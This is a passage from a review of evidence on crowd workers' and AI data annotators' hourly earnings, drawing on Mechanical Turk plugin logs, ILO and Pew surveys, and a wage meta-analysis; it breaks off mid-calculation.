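The share of tasks reported with a specific pay rate rose by three quarters, mainly because more researchers mentioned payment. Among tasks reported as paid, that share rose only from 64% to 66%. Even in the later period, more than two thirds of all tasks had no pay figure, although some of these were unpaid, such as those where researchers did their own labelling.

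The share of tasks done by crowd workers also fell, from 47% in the earlier period to 25% in the later one, as researchers turned more to students, hired assistants and experts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this shift. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers by searching titles and abstracts for words connected with annotation, and warn that this probably makes reporting look better than it is across the field.

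Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists that authors fill in when they submit a paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics introduced one in 2022, modelled on a 2021 checklist from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether the 2022 checklist affected a reporting score that covers pay and other details, such as the training and number of annotators. The score was already rising before 2022, and it rose more slowly afterwards. They found no evidence of a large immediate improvement, and suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Papers that used people to judge a model's output continued to report less about pay and recruitment than papers that built datasets.

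In the NeurIPS checklist, researchers state whether a paper with crowdsourcing or human subjects includes the instructions given to participants and "details about compensation (if any)". According to the checklist, the conference's code of ethics requires at least the minimum wage of the data collector's country. Researchers don't have to report hours, and they can skip the question by answering that it doesn't apply. *AgentForesight* (2026) reasonably answers "N/A" because a language model did all the annotation. *ReasoningShield* (2025) gives the same answer although human experts checked the data, on the grounds that they took part only as professional annotators. If that reading is acceptable, researchers don't have to report pay for people whose job is labelling data.

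*MedFabric* (2026) gives more detail. Its three annotators, who had biomedical training, earned $50 an hour, which the paper compares with the local minimum wage. Before starting, each annotator also joined a call explaining the work. The hourly rate alone doesn't show whether they were paid for the call.

### Earlier research on earnings

Hara and colleagues say that several people had studied workers' earnings before 2018. They cite Ipeirotis's 2010 analysis both as market research and as evidence that workers typically earn a fraction of the US minimum wage. Workers were asked about their pay for Hitlin's 2016 report for Pew and for a 2016 survey by Janine Berg of the International Labour Organization. Martin and colleagues collected forum posts in which workers compared their earnings for 2012.

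Hara and colleagues object that workers may misjudge their earnings in surveys and forum posts, and that such data are often too coarse to show how earnings vary. A more basic problem with the forum posts is that Martin and colleagues didn't know how many hours the workers had worked, which they say rules out an easy comparison with ordinary jobs. One worker reported making $14,476.93 in the year, which is $6.96 an hour for someone working 40 hours every week and $13.92 for someone working 20.

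Still, the self-reports had the general level of pay about right. They suggested typical earnings of $1 to $6 an hour, and Hara and colleagues say their own median validates them. In 2018 researchers lacked a large record of individual tasks and times, from which they could calculate how earnings were distributed and how much time went unpaid. The claim of a gap is correct if it refers to that kind of data, but researchers had already looked at what workers earned.

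A single paper on prices can fairly treat wages as a different subject. Singer and Mittal's proof about spending a fixed budget is no less correct because they didn't ask whether the workers could live on the money. But readers take figures from pricing studies as evidence about wages. Hara and colleagues cite Horton and Chilton's paper alongside the surveys as evidence of low earnings, although its main result is a reservation wage. Readers could misread the hourly rates that experimenters plan to pay in the same way.

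The defence also doesn't explain why so few researchers studied what workers earn, when hundreds of papers a year relied on this labour by the end of the 2010s. Even requesters had reason to want to know, since Hara and colleagues point to research that links poor working conditions with low-quality work and high turnover.

### Research on AI training data

Researchers have since collected much more evidence from the people who prepare data for AI. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) draws on questionnaires and interviews with 220 workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes evidence from 134 data workers in Kenya, and *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) studies people who use microtask platforms there. This work covers countries and employers that the Mechanical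 Turk recordings missed, but most of it depends on what workers remember and choose to report, so task-by-task records are still scarce.

Researchers have also applied the requester's question to AI training data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) looks for ways to monitor and pay people who choose between chatbot answers, with the stated aim of improving data quality. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tests a bonus for 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. They received it only if they answered every "golden question" correctly. These are test items with known answers, mixed in with the real work. Both papers extend the bonus research described earlier from spelling errors to chatbot answers. *Digital Labor* (2025), a review of 143 papers from 2015 to 2024, found that many researchers describe the tasks people do, but few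 work out practical ways to secure fair wages.

AI companies disclose less than academics do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human judgments, describes such work in industry as closed, with few tools for auditing it. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Google's reports on its Gemini models describe only in broad terms how the company prepares annotators, and don't say how much preference data it collected. Outsiders therefore can't even estimate pay by dividing the budget by the amount of work.

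The most systematic check on companies is a yearly scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) included a point for disclosing the wages of people who do data labour, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) still listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers were opaque. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) combined pay, location and labour protections in one question. The 13 companies averaged 9.2 out of 34 on the group of questions that includes it, which covers the resources that go into a model. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on this group, so neither got the point for data labour, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored three at most. The average for the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures aren't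 directly comparable because 55 of the 100 questions were new and some of the old ones had become stricter.

A company can get the point without publishing a wage. If another firm holds the information, Wan and colleagues generally give a developer credit for admitting that it doesn't have the information and naming the firm that does. Some disclosures are also too vague to use. In a statement on Claude 2, which *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) gives as an example of a wage entry, Anthropic said that workers on Mechanical Turk were paid by the task with frequent bonuses, and that those hired through the freelance site Upwork received "significantly above" California's minimum wage. It gave no hourly figure for either group.

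*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes an open dataset of human judgments, at least acknowledges unpaid time. One of its two suppliers, Translated, limits sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs so that they spend less time looking for work. The paper adds that Translated's "active annotators" earn at least their local minimum wage, but this may cover only the hours they spend on jobs, not the hours they spend waiting between them.

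## Earnings measured from recordings of work

To measure unpaid time, researchers need to know what workers do outside the tasks they submit. On Mechanical Turk, browser plugins recorded some of this. The largest set of logs comes from the Crowd Workers plugin, which Hara and colleagues used. It covers 3.8 million tasks that 2,676 people submitted or returned between September 2014 and January 2017, mostly in the last year or so of that period.

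The median worker had about 128 recorded tasks and six hours of recorded time, but one worker did 107,432 tasks and 135 workers did only one. The plugin logged each task's reward, when the worker accepted it, and when they submitted or returned it. It did not log keystrokes or mouse movements, which might have contained personal information, so the researchers could not directly tell whether someone was working or taking a break.

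### From timestamps to an hourly wage

The simplest calculation divides a worker's total rewards by the total time between accepting tasks and submitting or returning them. Hara and colleagues call this the interval-based method. A returned task adds time but no pay.

This method overcounts working time when tasks overlap. Suppose a worker accepts three ten-cent receipts at once and types them out in turn, taking a minute over each. The log records one minute for the first receipt, two for the second and three for the third, because it times each receipt from when the worker accepted it. The total is six minutes for three minutes of typing. The method also leaves out any time between submitting one task and accepting the next.

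The cluster-based method deals with both problems by grouping tasks into stretches of continuous work. If the gap between one task's submission and the next one's acceptance is shorter than a threshold D, both tasks go into the same cluster. The hourly wage for a cluster C is then

W(C) = total rewards in C / (last submission time in C − first acceptance time in C)

A worker's hourly wage is their total pay divided by the total length of their clusters. With D = 0, only overlapping tasks are in the same cluster, so the method counts overlapping time only once but still ignores gaps between tasks. With D = 1 minute, it also counts short gaps as work. Hara and colleagues chose one minute because the number of clusters drops sharply as D rises to one minute and then levels off, which suggests that most gaps within a working session are shorter than that.

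If the worker with three receipts then takes 45 seconds to find a fourth and a minute to type it, they have earned 40 cents in all.

- Interval method: 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 minutes, or $3.43 an hour
- Clusters with D = 0: 3 + 1 = 4 minutes, or $6.00 an hour
- Clusters with D = 1 minute: 3 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 minutes, or $5.05 an hour

The choice of method mattered less in the real data, where about 70% of tasks did not overlap with any other.

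### What the workers earned

Hara and colleagues calculated wages in two ways, for each task or cluster and for each worker.

| Method | Median per task or cluster | Mean per task or cluster | Median per worker | Mean per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | $2.54 | $5.66 | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| Clusters, D = 0 | $3.18 | $6.19 | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| Clusters, D = 1 minute | $1.77 | $4.80 | $1.99 | $3.32 |

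The median worker earned about $2 an hour under all of the methods. Under the interval method, only 111 workers (4.2%) averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Total earnings per worker had a mean of $95.96 and a median of $11.90.

The mean implies that the whole group earned about $256,000. Dividing that by the 143,981 hours in the interval data gives $1.78 an hour. Merging overlaps and including short gaps brings the total to 103,030 hours and the wage to $2.48. These pooled figures give most weight to the people who worked the longest, so heavy users of the site, as a group, also earned far less than the minimum wage.

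The per-worker figures are the best measure of what people earned. Hara and colleagues explain that averages over tasks or clusters are higher because a few workers did many well-paid tasks. With D = 0, 23.5% of clusters reached $7.25 an hour, but a far smaller share of workers did.

The paper's introduction mixes the two kinds of average. It reports that the median and mean wages rise to $3.18 and $6.19 if unpaid work is ignored, but these are averages over clusters, which still include returned tasks. Comparing them with the per-worker figures of $1.77 and $3.13 makes unpaid work seem to cut workers' pay almost in half. The per-worker figures by the same method are $2.11 and $3.48.

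A similar problem affects estimates of how much gaps between tasks lower pay. Including gaps of up to a minute cuts the median per cluster from $3.18 to $1.77, which Hara and colleagues take as a sign that this unpaid time noticeably affects wages. But the gaps add less than 5% to total working time, and the median per worker falls only from $2.11 to $1.99. The larger drop probably comes mostly from regrouping the tasks. The number of clusters falls from 2.56 million to about 635,000, so a long run of well-paid tasks that used to count hundreds of times now counts once.

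### Where the unpaid time went

Workers returned 12.8% of the tasks in the cleaned data, and those tasks took 45,778 of the 143,981 hours, almost a third. Gaps of up to a minute between tasks took about 4,600 hours. Rejected tasks took the least time. Where the plugin recorded the outcome, requesters rejected 0.6% of tasks, which took 240 of 33,370 hours (0.7%).

In the formula used earlier for the receipts job, r is therefore about 0.006 and u is about 0.5, meaning about half a minute of unpaid time for every minute on submitted tasks. Dividing the group's $256,000 by the 98,202 hours spent on submitted tasks gives $2.61 an hour. Including the time spent on returned tasks lowers this to $1.78.

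However, the 45,778 hours recorded for returned tasks probably include a lot of time when nobody was working on them. The median returned task took 28 seconds, while the mean was over six minutes. If they had all taken the median time, the total would have been about 3,500 hours, so most of the hours come from a minority of very long returns. Some of those were presumably real unpaid work, such as a half-hour survey that broke on the last page. In other cases the worker may have accepted a task and forgotten about it. Hara and colleagues removed the shortest and longest 5% of submitted tasks to deal with this sort of error, but the counts in the paper indicate that they did not trim the returned tasks.

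Overlapping task times add to the uncertainty. If a worker reserves twenty tasks, does twelve and returns the other eight without starting them, time is still recorded for those eight. Merging overlaps removes 45,554 hours from the total, almost exactly the time recorded for returned tasks. That may be a coincidence, since submitted tasks also overlap with each other. But the published totals are consistent with anything from about 200 hours spent on returned tasks alone to the full 45,778. Hara and colleagues conclude that returned tasks lower the hourly wage more than gaps or rejections do. They may be right, but it isn't possible to tell from their data how much more.

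The time for gaps, by contrast, is an undercount. If a worker spends ten minutes looking for a decent task, the search falls between two clusters and is not counted. The 4,600 hours include only the shortest searches, plus time spent waiting for pages to load.

The low rejection rate leaves out tasks with no recorded outcome, which were more than two thirds of the total. Hara and colleagues also point out that workers avoid rejection by returning tasks they are unsure about. Some of the pay that workers lose to the risk of rejection may therefore appear in the data as returned tasks. The 240 hours also don't include what workers lose when a lower approval rate shuts them out of other work.

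### Why requesters' average pay was so much higher

The average requester in these data paid $11.58 an hour, more than three times the mean wage per worker. Both figures can be correct because the requester average gives every requester equal weight, however much work they offered. In the logs, 3,667 requesters had only one task each, while one requester had 405,709.

Suppose that nine requesters each need one hour of work and pay $12.50 an hour, while a tenth needs 1,000 hours and pays $2.00.

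- Average over requesters: (9 × $12.50 + $2.00) / 10 = $11.45 an hour
- Average over hours worked: (9 × $12.50 + 1,000 × $2.00) / 1,009 = $2.09 an hour

Nine out of ten requesters in this example pay well, and almost all the work is badly paid.

A few very high rates also raised the real average. The median requester paid $4.57 an hour, and about 27% of requesters paid more than $7.25. Most of the better-paying requesters had fewer than ten tasks in the logs. The requesters' figures also leave out returned tasks and tasks with no reward, which account for much of the time that lowers workers' pay.

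The badly paid bulk work was largely transcription. Tasks that involved transcribing images, like the receipts job, paid a median of $1.13 an hour, and transcribing data paid $1.24. Evaluating videos paid $10.30. Tasks with higher rewards generally paid more per hour. A simple statistical model predicted $2.06 an hour for a one-cent task and $8.84 for a one-dollar task. But the reward explained only 18% of the variation in (transformed) hourly pay between groups of tasks, so many low-reward tasks paid well per hour and many high-reward tasks did not. Tasks that required a qualification paid only slightly more overall, with a median of $2.63 an hour against $2.45 for those that required none.

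Averaging over tasks gives yet another figure. Litman, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *The persistence of pay inequality*, used records from CloudResearch, a service that helps academics run studies on Mechanical Turk. They had nearly five million tasks by 22,271 workers from January 2016 to June 2017, and estimated mean pay at $5.70 an hour. They included a task only if the worker completed it and the requester paid for it. The closest figure in Hara and colleagues' data is the mean per task after dropping all tasks that paid nothing, which is $6.53. (The agreement may be partly luck. CloudResearch handles research studies, and the survey tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs averaged $9.30.)

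These measures are all reasonable, but they describe different things. A requester could truthfully report paying $12 an hour for a survey taken by people who averaged $2 an hour over the week.

### Who installed the plugin

The volunteers who installed the plugin may well have been less experienced than most workers, which could make the medians too low. *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market* (Adams-Prassl, 2021), which uses the same plugin's logs, notes that the plugin was designed for less experienced workers, since people with enough technical skill could get most of its functions from software that workers had written. The plugin also displayed hourly rates, and volunteers who made good use of them would have earned more than they otherwise would, which could make the medians too high. Nobody has measured either bias.

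The data on the 4.2% who earned more than $7.25 an hour are weak. Half of these workers had 12 recorded tasks or fewer, which might be less than half an hour's work. With so short a record, one lucky survey or one broken task can determine whether a worker appears to earn more than the minimum wage. Hara and colleagues infer from the low counts that experience on the platform does not explain the high wages, but the plugin logged only what people did while it was installed, so someone with 12 recorded tasks could have done thousands before.

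The wage figures also include only the posted reward, because the plugin did not log bonuses. They would therefore understate the pay of workers whose tasks had a low base payment and a large bonus.

Comparing all workers with a US minimum wage is also a problem, because the 2018 study had no information on where they lived. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* cites the study for the claim that 95% of workers earn less than their local minimum wage, which it could not have shown. Hara, Milland and colleagues (2019) partly addressed this in a follow-up, *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk*, by matching work logs to an online survey. They found average earnings of $3.01 an hour in the United States and $1.41 in India. Workers in the United States therefore averaged less than half the federal minimum wage, so the low overall figure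 does not come only from workers in countries with lower wages.

### Tracking the unpaid work itself

The Crowd Workers logs show gaps between tasks but little of what people did during them. For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), Toxtli, Suri and Savage built a plugin to record this activity. It detected which Mechanical Turk page a worker had open and whether they were moving the mouse, scrolling or typing. The study counted time on the search page, the earnings page or the form for writing to requesters as invisible labour, meaning unpaid activity that the paid work depends on. It also counted time on tasks that workers returned or that timed out.

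The researchers recorded 100 workers for a week, 41 of them in the United States and 45 in India. The workers did 40,903 tasks. They spent a median of 67 minutes a day on tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid "invisible labour". The median hourly wage was $3.76 for time on tasks and $2.83, about a quarter less, with the unpaid time included.

Toxtli and colleagues meant these estimates to be cautious. They did not count breaks or reading instructions as either paid or invisible work, because earlier researchers disagreed about how to classify them and because they wanted to avoid "being labeled as 'exaggerated activists'". They measured reading instructions as the time between accepting a task and first interacting with it. That time is part of the job, so leaving it out makes the hourly wage look higher. Unlike Hara and colleagues, they included bonuses, because they took each day's income from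 the worker's dashboard.

They also compare their $3.76 with the $3.18 from 2018 and conclude that the two instruments give roughly the same result. But the $3.18 is the median per cluster, and the median per worker by the same method was $2.11, so the results match less closely than they thought.

The wages are also hard to reconcile with other numbers in the paper. Median daily earnings were $8.07, and dividing that by the median 67 minutes of paid tasks gives $7.23 an hour, nearly double the reported $3.76. One median divided by another need not equal the median wage, but the paper does not explain such a big difference. Another table groups workers by how they felt about the time they spent on invisible labour, and the groups' median recorded times range from 40 minutes to 2 hours 23 minutes a day. The median for all workers can't be 33 minutes if every group's median is higher, so the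 paper must have used at least two different measures. Unpaid work probably does take a substantial part of the day, but the exact wages are less certain.

The activities themselves are informative. These are some of the largest by daily time:

| Unpaid activity | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day | Share of workers who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on tasks that ran out of time | 4.5 | 32.3 | 37% |
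| Starting tasks and returning them | 4.2 | 11.2 | 92% |
| Checking the dashboard | 2.8 | 10.6 | 97% |
| Watching requesters' profiles for new tasks | 1.1 | 15.0 | 69% |
| Searching the general task list | 0.9 | 3.6 | 96% |

Returned tasks took more time here than searching the general list, which gives some support to Hara and colleagues' ranking. However, watching profiles was also a kind of search, and it had a higher mean. Tasks that timed out were rarer but wasted a lot of time when they did. The workers who lost the most time this way tended to be those who had accepted many tasks at once to keep others from taking them, and couldn't reach them all before the deadline.

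Toxtli and colleagues conclude that payment-related activities, which include checking earnings and timed-out tasks, took the most time. Their median was 13 minutes a day, compared with 11 for watching and searching for work. But the mean was 14 minutes for payment-related activities and 28 for watching and searching, evidently because a few people spent hours waiting for good tasks to appear.

Workers with Amazon's "Masters" status, given to those with a strong record, spent about 20% of their time on invisible labour, compared with 43% for other workers. Masters may have known more about how to find work, or the status may have given them easier access to it. Only 21 of the 100 workers were Masters, and Toxtli and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. The unpaid share was also higher in India than in the United States (45% against 23%), but the difference in invisible labour time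 between workers in the two countries was not statistically significant.

Before the recording started, workers gave a median estimate of two hours a day for unpaid activities, and most estimated more time than the plugin later recorded. The plugin's cautious definitions may explain some of this difference, since workers could reasonably have counted reading instructions as unpaid time.

### Timing a task, and predicting what it will pay

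All these wage figures depend on how long each task took. *TurkScanner* (Saito, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) tested three ways of measuring that time, using a plugin that timed 84 workers' tasks over ten days in October 2018. The first timer ran from acceptance to submission, the second ran only while the task's browser tab was in focus, and workers started and stopped the third with a button. After each task, the worker chose the most accurate time or typed in their own.

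Workers chose the simple time from acceptance to submission for 50% of tasks, the button for 33%, the tab timer for 10% and their own figure for 7%, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the button. Hardly anyone ever paused the button. When workers chose the button's time, it was within ten seconds of the simple time in 85% of cases. So for more than three quarters of tasks, the time workers picked was practically the same as the one Hara and colleagues had used.

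This supports the interval method, with some reservations. Saito and colleagues asked only about submitted tasks, so they can't tell whether the timing is accurate for returned ones, where it is most in doubt. They also couldn't check whether workers used the button properly. They paid workers a bonus of five cents per task for using the button and another five for answering the question. The combined ten cents was as much as many tasks paid, so workers had a reason to do more short tasks than usual and to click through the question quickly.

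The median task in this study paid $4.23 an hour, and 30% paid more than $7.25. Like the per-task figures from 2018, this median is taken over tasks, and it leaves out returned tasks, time spent searching for work, and bonuses. The nearest equivalent in Hara and colleagues' data is the median of $3.31 per task after removing tasks that paid nothing. The $4.23 figure therefore does not mean that workers' wages doubled from $2 in two years.

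The study's main purpose was to predict hourly pay for tasks that nobody had done before. Existing tools could show what a task had paid other workers, which doesn't help the first person to see it. TurkScanner used about 150 pieces of information, including the reward, the number of words on the page, the requester's ratings on workers' review sites and the worker's own history. It estimated the working time from these with a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, then divided the reward by that time to get the hourly wage. The researchers tested it on workers whose records they had left out of the training data.

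TurkScanner predicted a wage within 75% of the true one for 69.6% of tasks. This is a wide margin, since any prediction from $1.50 to $10.50 an hour would count as a success for a task that really paid $6.00. TurkScanner also tended to overestimate the time for tasks of under a minute and underestimate it for those of over ten minutes, so very short tasks looked worse paid than they were and long ones looked better. It often missed the best-paid tasks, many of which were surveys on outside websites, because the Mechanical Turk page contained little text to go on. A rough prediction could still help workers avoid the worst-paid tasks, and other researchers have run trials to test whether worker tools raise pay.

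### What the recordings miss

Later log studies have mostly reused the Crowd Workers data or recorded workers as part of an experiment. For *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024), workers installed a plugin that tracked their hourly wages for seven days before the researchers tried anything else. The researchers paid them $2 to install it and complete a survey, plus 50 cents for each day they kept it. Payment may attract some workers who would never install a wage tracker unpaid, but it also favours those who are short of better-paid tasks.

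Adams-Prassl inferred workers' gender from their first names and found that women earned about 20% less per hour than men, although they chose similar tasks at similar piece rates. Women took 2.25 minutes per task on average, compared with 1.95 for men. They also took longer breaks between tasks and did fewer in one sitting, and both men and women worked faster when they did many tasks in quick succession. In a follow-up survey, the wage gap appeared only among workers with children. *The gender wage gap in an online labor market* (Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues, 2023) reports the same main results.

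If a parent leaves a task open for a minute to see to a child, the log counts the minute as work and the hourly wage falls. Adams-Prassl acknowledges this, but argues that tasks averaging two minutes leave little room for long breaks. Interruptions can also slow people down after they return to the screen, and that time really is work. The timestamps can't separate the two. (Litman and colleagues found a smaller gap of 10.5%, and about a quarter of it came from women choosing tasks with lower advertised pay, so the two sets of records disagree about whether task choice matters.)

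The Crowd Workers plugin also did not record some work. It logged visits to only a few of the workers' forums, and Hara and colleagues did not add that time to the hours worked. They also could not see which scripts people used to speed up or automate their work. None of these plugins could record what a worker did on another platform.

Some time is missing because of how the studies define work, not because of limits in the recording technology. A worker who keeps the site open through dinner in case a good batch appears is only partly working. Toxtli and colleagues counted such time only when the worker was active on the page, and Hara and colleagues counted it only if the gap was under a minute. An employer who required the same person to stay by the screen would probably have to pay for all of that time.

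## Earnings reported in surveys, and the pooled estimate

The plugins recorded one platform at a time, and most studies that used them had little information on where workers lived or what else they earned. Surveys can cover all of this, but they rely on workers' memory. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN labour agency, surveyed microtask workers in 2015 and 2017, and Pew surveyed them in 2016.

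### Who answered, and what the researchers asked

*Income security in the on-demand economy* (Berg, 2016) reports on the first ILO survey, which had 1,167 eligible respondents. There were 686 Americans and 128 Indians on Mechanical Turk, and 353 people on CrowdFlower, a similar platform that accepted workers from any country. On Mechanical Turk, only workers with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more could take part. Berg wanted respondents who knew the work well, so the survey missed beginners and people who had tried it and given up.

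The ILO asked people what they earned from crowd work in a typical week, how many hours they spent on paid tasks, and how many on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks or taking qualification tests. Dividing the earnings by all those hours gives the effective hourly wage.

Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018), in *Digital labour platforms and the future of work*, reused the first survey's wording in the second and added three platforms (Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific). They dropped 995 of the 3,345 participants for not finishing, failing attention checks or answering more than once. They excluded 46% of respondents on Microworkers and 48% of those in Africa, so the figures for these groups come from only the more careful half or so of respondents. About 2% of the sample claimed to work more than the 168 hours in a week. The researchers removed these answers too, along with the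 highest and lowest 1% of hourly wages on each platform.

For Pew, Hitlin surveyed 3,370 workers in the United States and asked 2,884 of them to choose the range that roughly matched their hourly earnings on Mechanical Turk. The question didn't mention unpaid time, so some workers may have counted it and others not. Just over half (52%) chose the lowest range, $4.99 or less, so the median was below $5, but the survey can't show how far below.

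### Reported hourly pay

These are the ILO's results in US dollars per hour:

| Where the ILO recruited the workers | Median, paid time only | Median, all time | Mean, all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, US, 2015 | 6.00 | 4.66 | 5.56 |
| Mechanical Turk, US, 2017 | 7.50 | 5.63 | 6.54 |
| Mechanical Turk, India, 2015 | 2.19 | 1.66 | 2.95 |
| Mechanical Turk, India, 2017 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 2.53 |
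| CrowdFlower, 2015 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| CrowdFlower, 2017 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.95 |
| Prolific, 2017 | 4.55 | 3.56 | 4.26 |
| Clickworker, 2017 | 3.19 | 2.13 | 3.19 |
| Microworkers, 2017 | 1.60 | 1.01 | 2.15 |
| All workers, 2015 | 4.39 | 3.33 | 4.26 |
| All workers, 2017 | 3.00 | 2.16 | 3.31 |

The rows for single platforms may include earnings from other platforms. The ILO asked about earnings from crowd work in general, and almost half of the 2017 respondents had used more than one platform in the previous month. The Microworkers row, for example, shows what people recruited on Microworkers earned from all their crowd work.

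The rows for all workers show lower pay in 2017 than in 2015 because the mix of workers in the sample changed. Americans on Mechanical Turk, the best-paid group, made up 62% of the wage data in 2015 and only 11% in 2017, though their own pay went up.

In 2017, 48% of those Americans earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour counting only paid time, and 64% did counting unpaid time as well. In Pew's survey a year earlier, the share below $7.25 was between 83% and 90%. The exact figure is unknown because one of the ranges ran from $7 to $7.99. Pew didn't require experience, which may explain some of the difference.

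Clickworker advertised average earnings of $9 an hour. Only 11% of its workers in the ILO survey reported earning that much when counting just their paid time, and 7% when counting unpaid time as well.

### How much time went unpaid

In 2015, workers reported an average of 28.4 hours of crowd work a week, of which 6.6 were unpaid. In 2017 they reported 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. In the formula used for the receipts job, that makes u one third, which lowers hourly pay by a quarter. Including unpaid time lowered the average for all workers by about that much, from $4.43 an hour to $3.31.

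Surveys differ widely on how much unpaid time reduces pay on Prolific. The platform asked researchers to pay participants at least $6.50 an hour, but this covered only the time spent completing a study, not the time spent finding one. The German trade union IG Metall surveyed 256 crowd workers, and Berg and colleagues report that most of those on Prolific spent just over an hour looking for work for every hour they worked. That would cut hourly pay by half or more. In the ILO survey, unpaid time lowered average pay on Prolific by only 22%. The IG Metall survey was much smaller, but the gap also suggests that people find it hard to estimate how long they spend searching.

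### How much workers depend on the money

In 2015, 38% of American and 49% of Indian respondents on Mechanical Turk told the ILO that crowd work was their main source of income. On CrowdFlower, the figure was 31%. People who depended on crowd work spent 36.5 hours a week on it, nine of them unpaid, compared with 23.5 hours for the others.

Pew's figure for Americans was lower. When Hitlin asked workers how much of their personal income in the previous week had come from Mechanical Turk, 25% said all or most and 53% said very little. The ILO's experience requirement probably explains part of the difference, since people who need the money are more likely to reach 500 tasks. Workers who depended on the site were not paid much better. Half of Pew's respondents who earned most of their income there made less than $5 an hour, compared with 54% of the rest.

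In 2017, crowd work was the main source of income for about 32% of the ILO's respondents, but even they got only 59% of their total income from it, and another 22% came from a spouse. Most respondents (88%) wanted to do more crowd work, on average 11.6 more hours a week. So a low weekly income could come from a shortage of tasks as well as from low hourly pay, and a higher price per task would not fix the shortage.

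### Differences between countries

Average hourly pay in 2017, counting both paid and unpaid working time, ranged from $1.33 in Africa to $4.70 in Northern America. It was $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific and $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia.

The measured pay gap between American and Indian workers on Mechanical Turk depends heavily on the method. In 2017, the American mean was 2.6 times the Indian mean, and the American median was 3.4 times the Indian median. After Berg and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics and type of task, Americans earned 4.6 times as much. The ratio of the means is the smallest because a few well-paid Indian workers raise the Indian mean. Adjusting for education and experience widens the gap because the Indian workers had more of both and would be expected to earn more.

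Adjusted for what money buys in each country, the Indian mean was $8.38 an hour and the American mean $6.45, but the medians were almost equal. With the adjustments for personal characteristics and tasks, Americans earned 36% more. Whether a typical Indian worker was better or worse off per hour than a typical American therefore depends on the measure used.

Part of the gap comes from unequal access to work. In the week of listings that Hitlin studied, 19% of task groups were open only to people in the United States. According to Berg and colleagues, requesters often reserved the best-paid tasks, such as writing and editing, for Americans.

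Low pay in dollars can still compare well with local jobs. In 2015, 18% of Indian respondents said they did crowd work mainly because it paid better than other available jobs, compared with 1% of Americans. A World Bank study of microworkers also found that people in low- and lower-middle-income countries could earn more than their statutory minimum wage. This finding doesn't show that most of them did so once unpaid time is counted.

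### Gender, age and experience

In the 2015 survey, women earned between 18% and 38% less per hour than men, depending on the platform. After adjustment for education, experience and other characteristics, the gap was statistically significant only among Americans on Mechanical Turk, for whom it shrank from 18% to 11%. In 2017, women earned more than men on average on Microworkers, about the same on Clickworker, and 5% to 18% less on the other platforms. After adjustment, most of these gaps were not significant, except on Prolific.

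In the ILO's regressions for American and Indian workers together, women on Mechanical Turk earned about 13% less than comparable men in 2015 and 11% less in 2017. The 2017 estimate isn't statistically significant, but it is nearly the same size and comes from 379 workers instead of 562, so it isn't evidence that the gap had closed. In Pew's survey, 59% of women and 47% of men reported earning less than $5 an hour, and the difference remained after Hitlin allowed for age, race, household income and hours.

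Children may be part of the reason, since Adams-Prassl found a gap only among workers who had them. In 2017, 13% of women told the ILO that they could only work from home, compared with 5% of men. Having a child under six made no significant difference to pay in the ILO's regressions, but the ILO didn't estimate separate effects for mothers and fathers.

Older workers also reported lower pay. In Pew's survey, 73% of people aged 50 or over made less than $5 an hour, compared with 46% of those under 30. In the ILO's 2017 regressions, workers earned about a sixth less than otherwise similar workers ten years younger.

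Rani and Furrer (2019), in *On-Demand Digital Economy*, used the 2017 survey to study whether experience gives microtask workers more secure work and income. In the ILO's regressions for Mechanical Turk, people with three or four years on the platform earned about 32% more per hour than those with seven to twelve months. Workers may learn to find better tasks, but those who never found any may also have left, which would raise the average pay of the remaining group even if nobody's pay had improved.

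### Pooling 22 studies

In *Hourly Wages in Crowdworking*, Hornuf and Vrankar (2022) pooled the results of earlier surveys and recordings in a meta-analysis. They found 856 publications that looked relevant, but 736 of these contained no wage for crowd work. Each included study had to report an hourly wage from the researchers' own data, or enough information to calculate one, and the number of data points behind it. This ruled out 67 studies that only repeated other people's figures. They also left out six experiments that reported only the wages the researchers paid, which are requesters' prices rather than workers' earnings.

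The remaining 22 studies supplied 105 average wages, calculated from 76,765 data points. A data point could be one person's survey answer or one recorded wage, sometimes for a single task, so there were far fewer workers than data points. Hornuf and Vrankar put the number of workers at 15,580 at least. They converted all the wages to 2021 prices.

They then grouped the wage figures by whether each counted unpaid time and by type of work. Besides microtasks, they covered online freelancing, meaning skilled projects such as programming or design that take hours or weeks. They had too few figures from design contests and similar competitions to calculate an average.

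Hornuf and Vrankar averaged the wages within each group in two ways. One gives each wage a weight equal to its number of data points, n. The other gives it a weight of 1/s², where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pay varied among the workers in that sample. In both cases

pooled wage = sum of (weight × wage) / sum of weights

Suppose one study surveys 100 people who earn an average of $3 an hour, with a standard deviation of $2, and another has records for 10,000 people who earn an average of $12 an hour, with a standard deviation of $10.

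- Weighted by data points: (100 × 3 + 10,000 × 12) / 10,100 = $11.91
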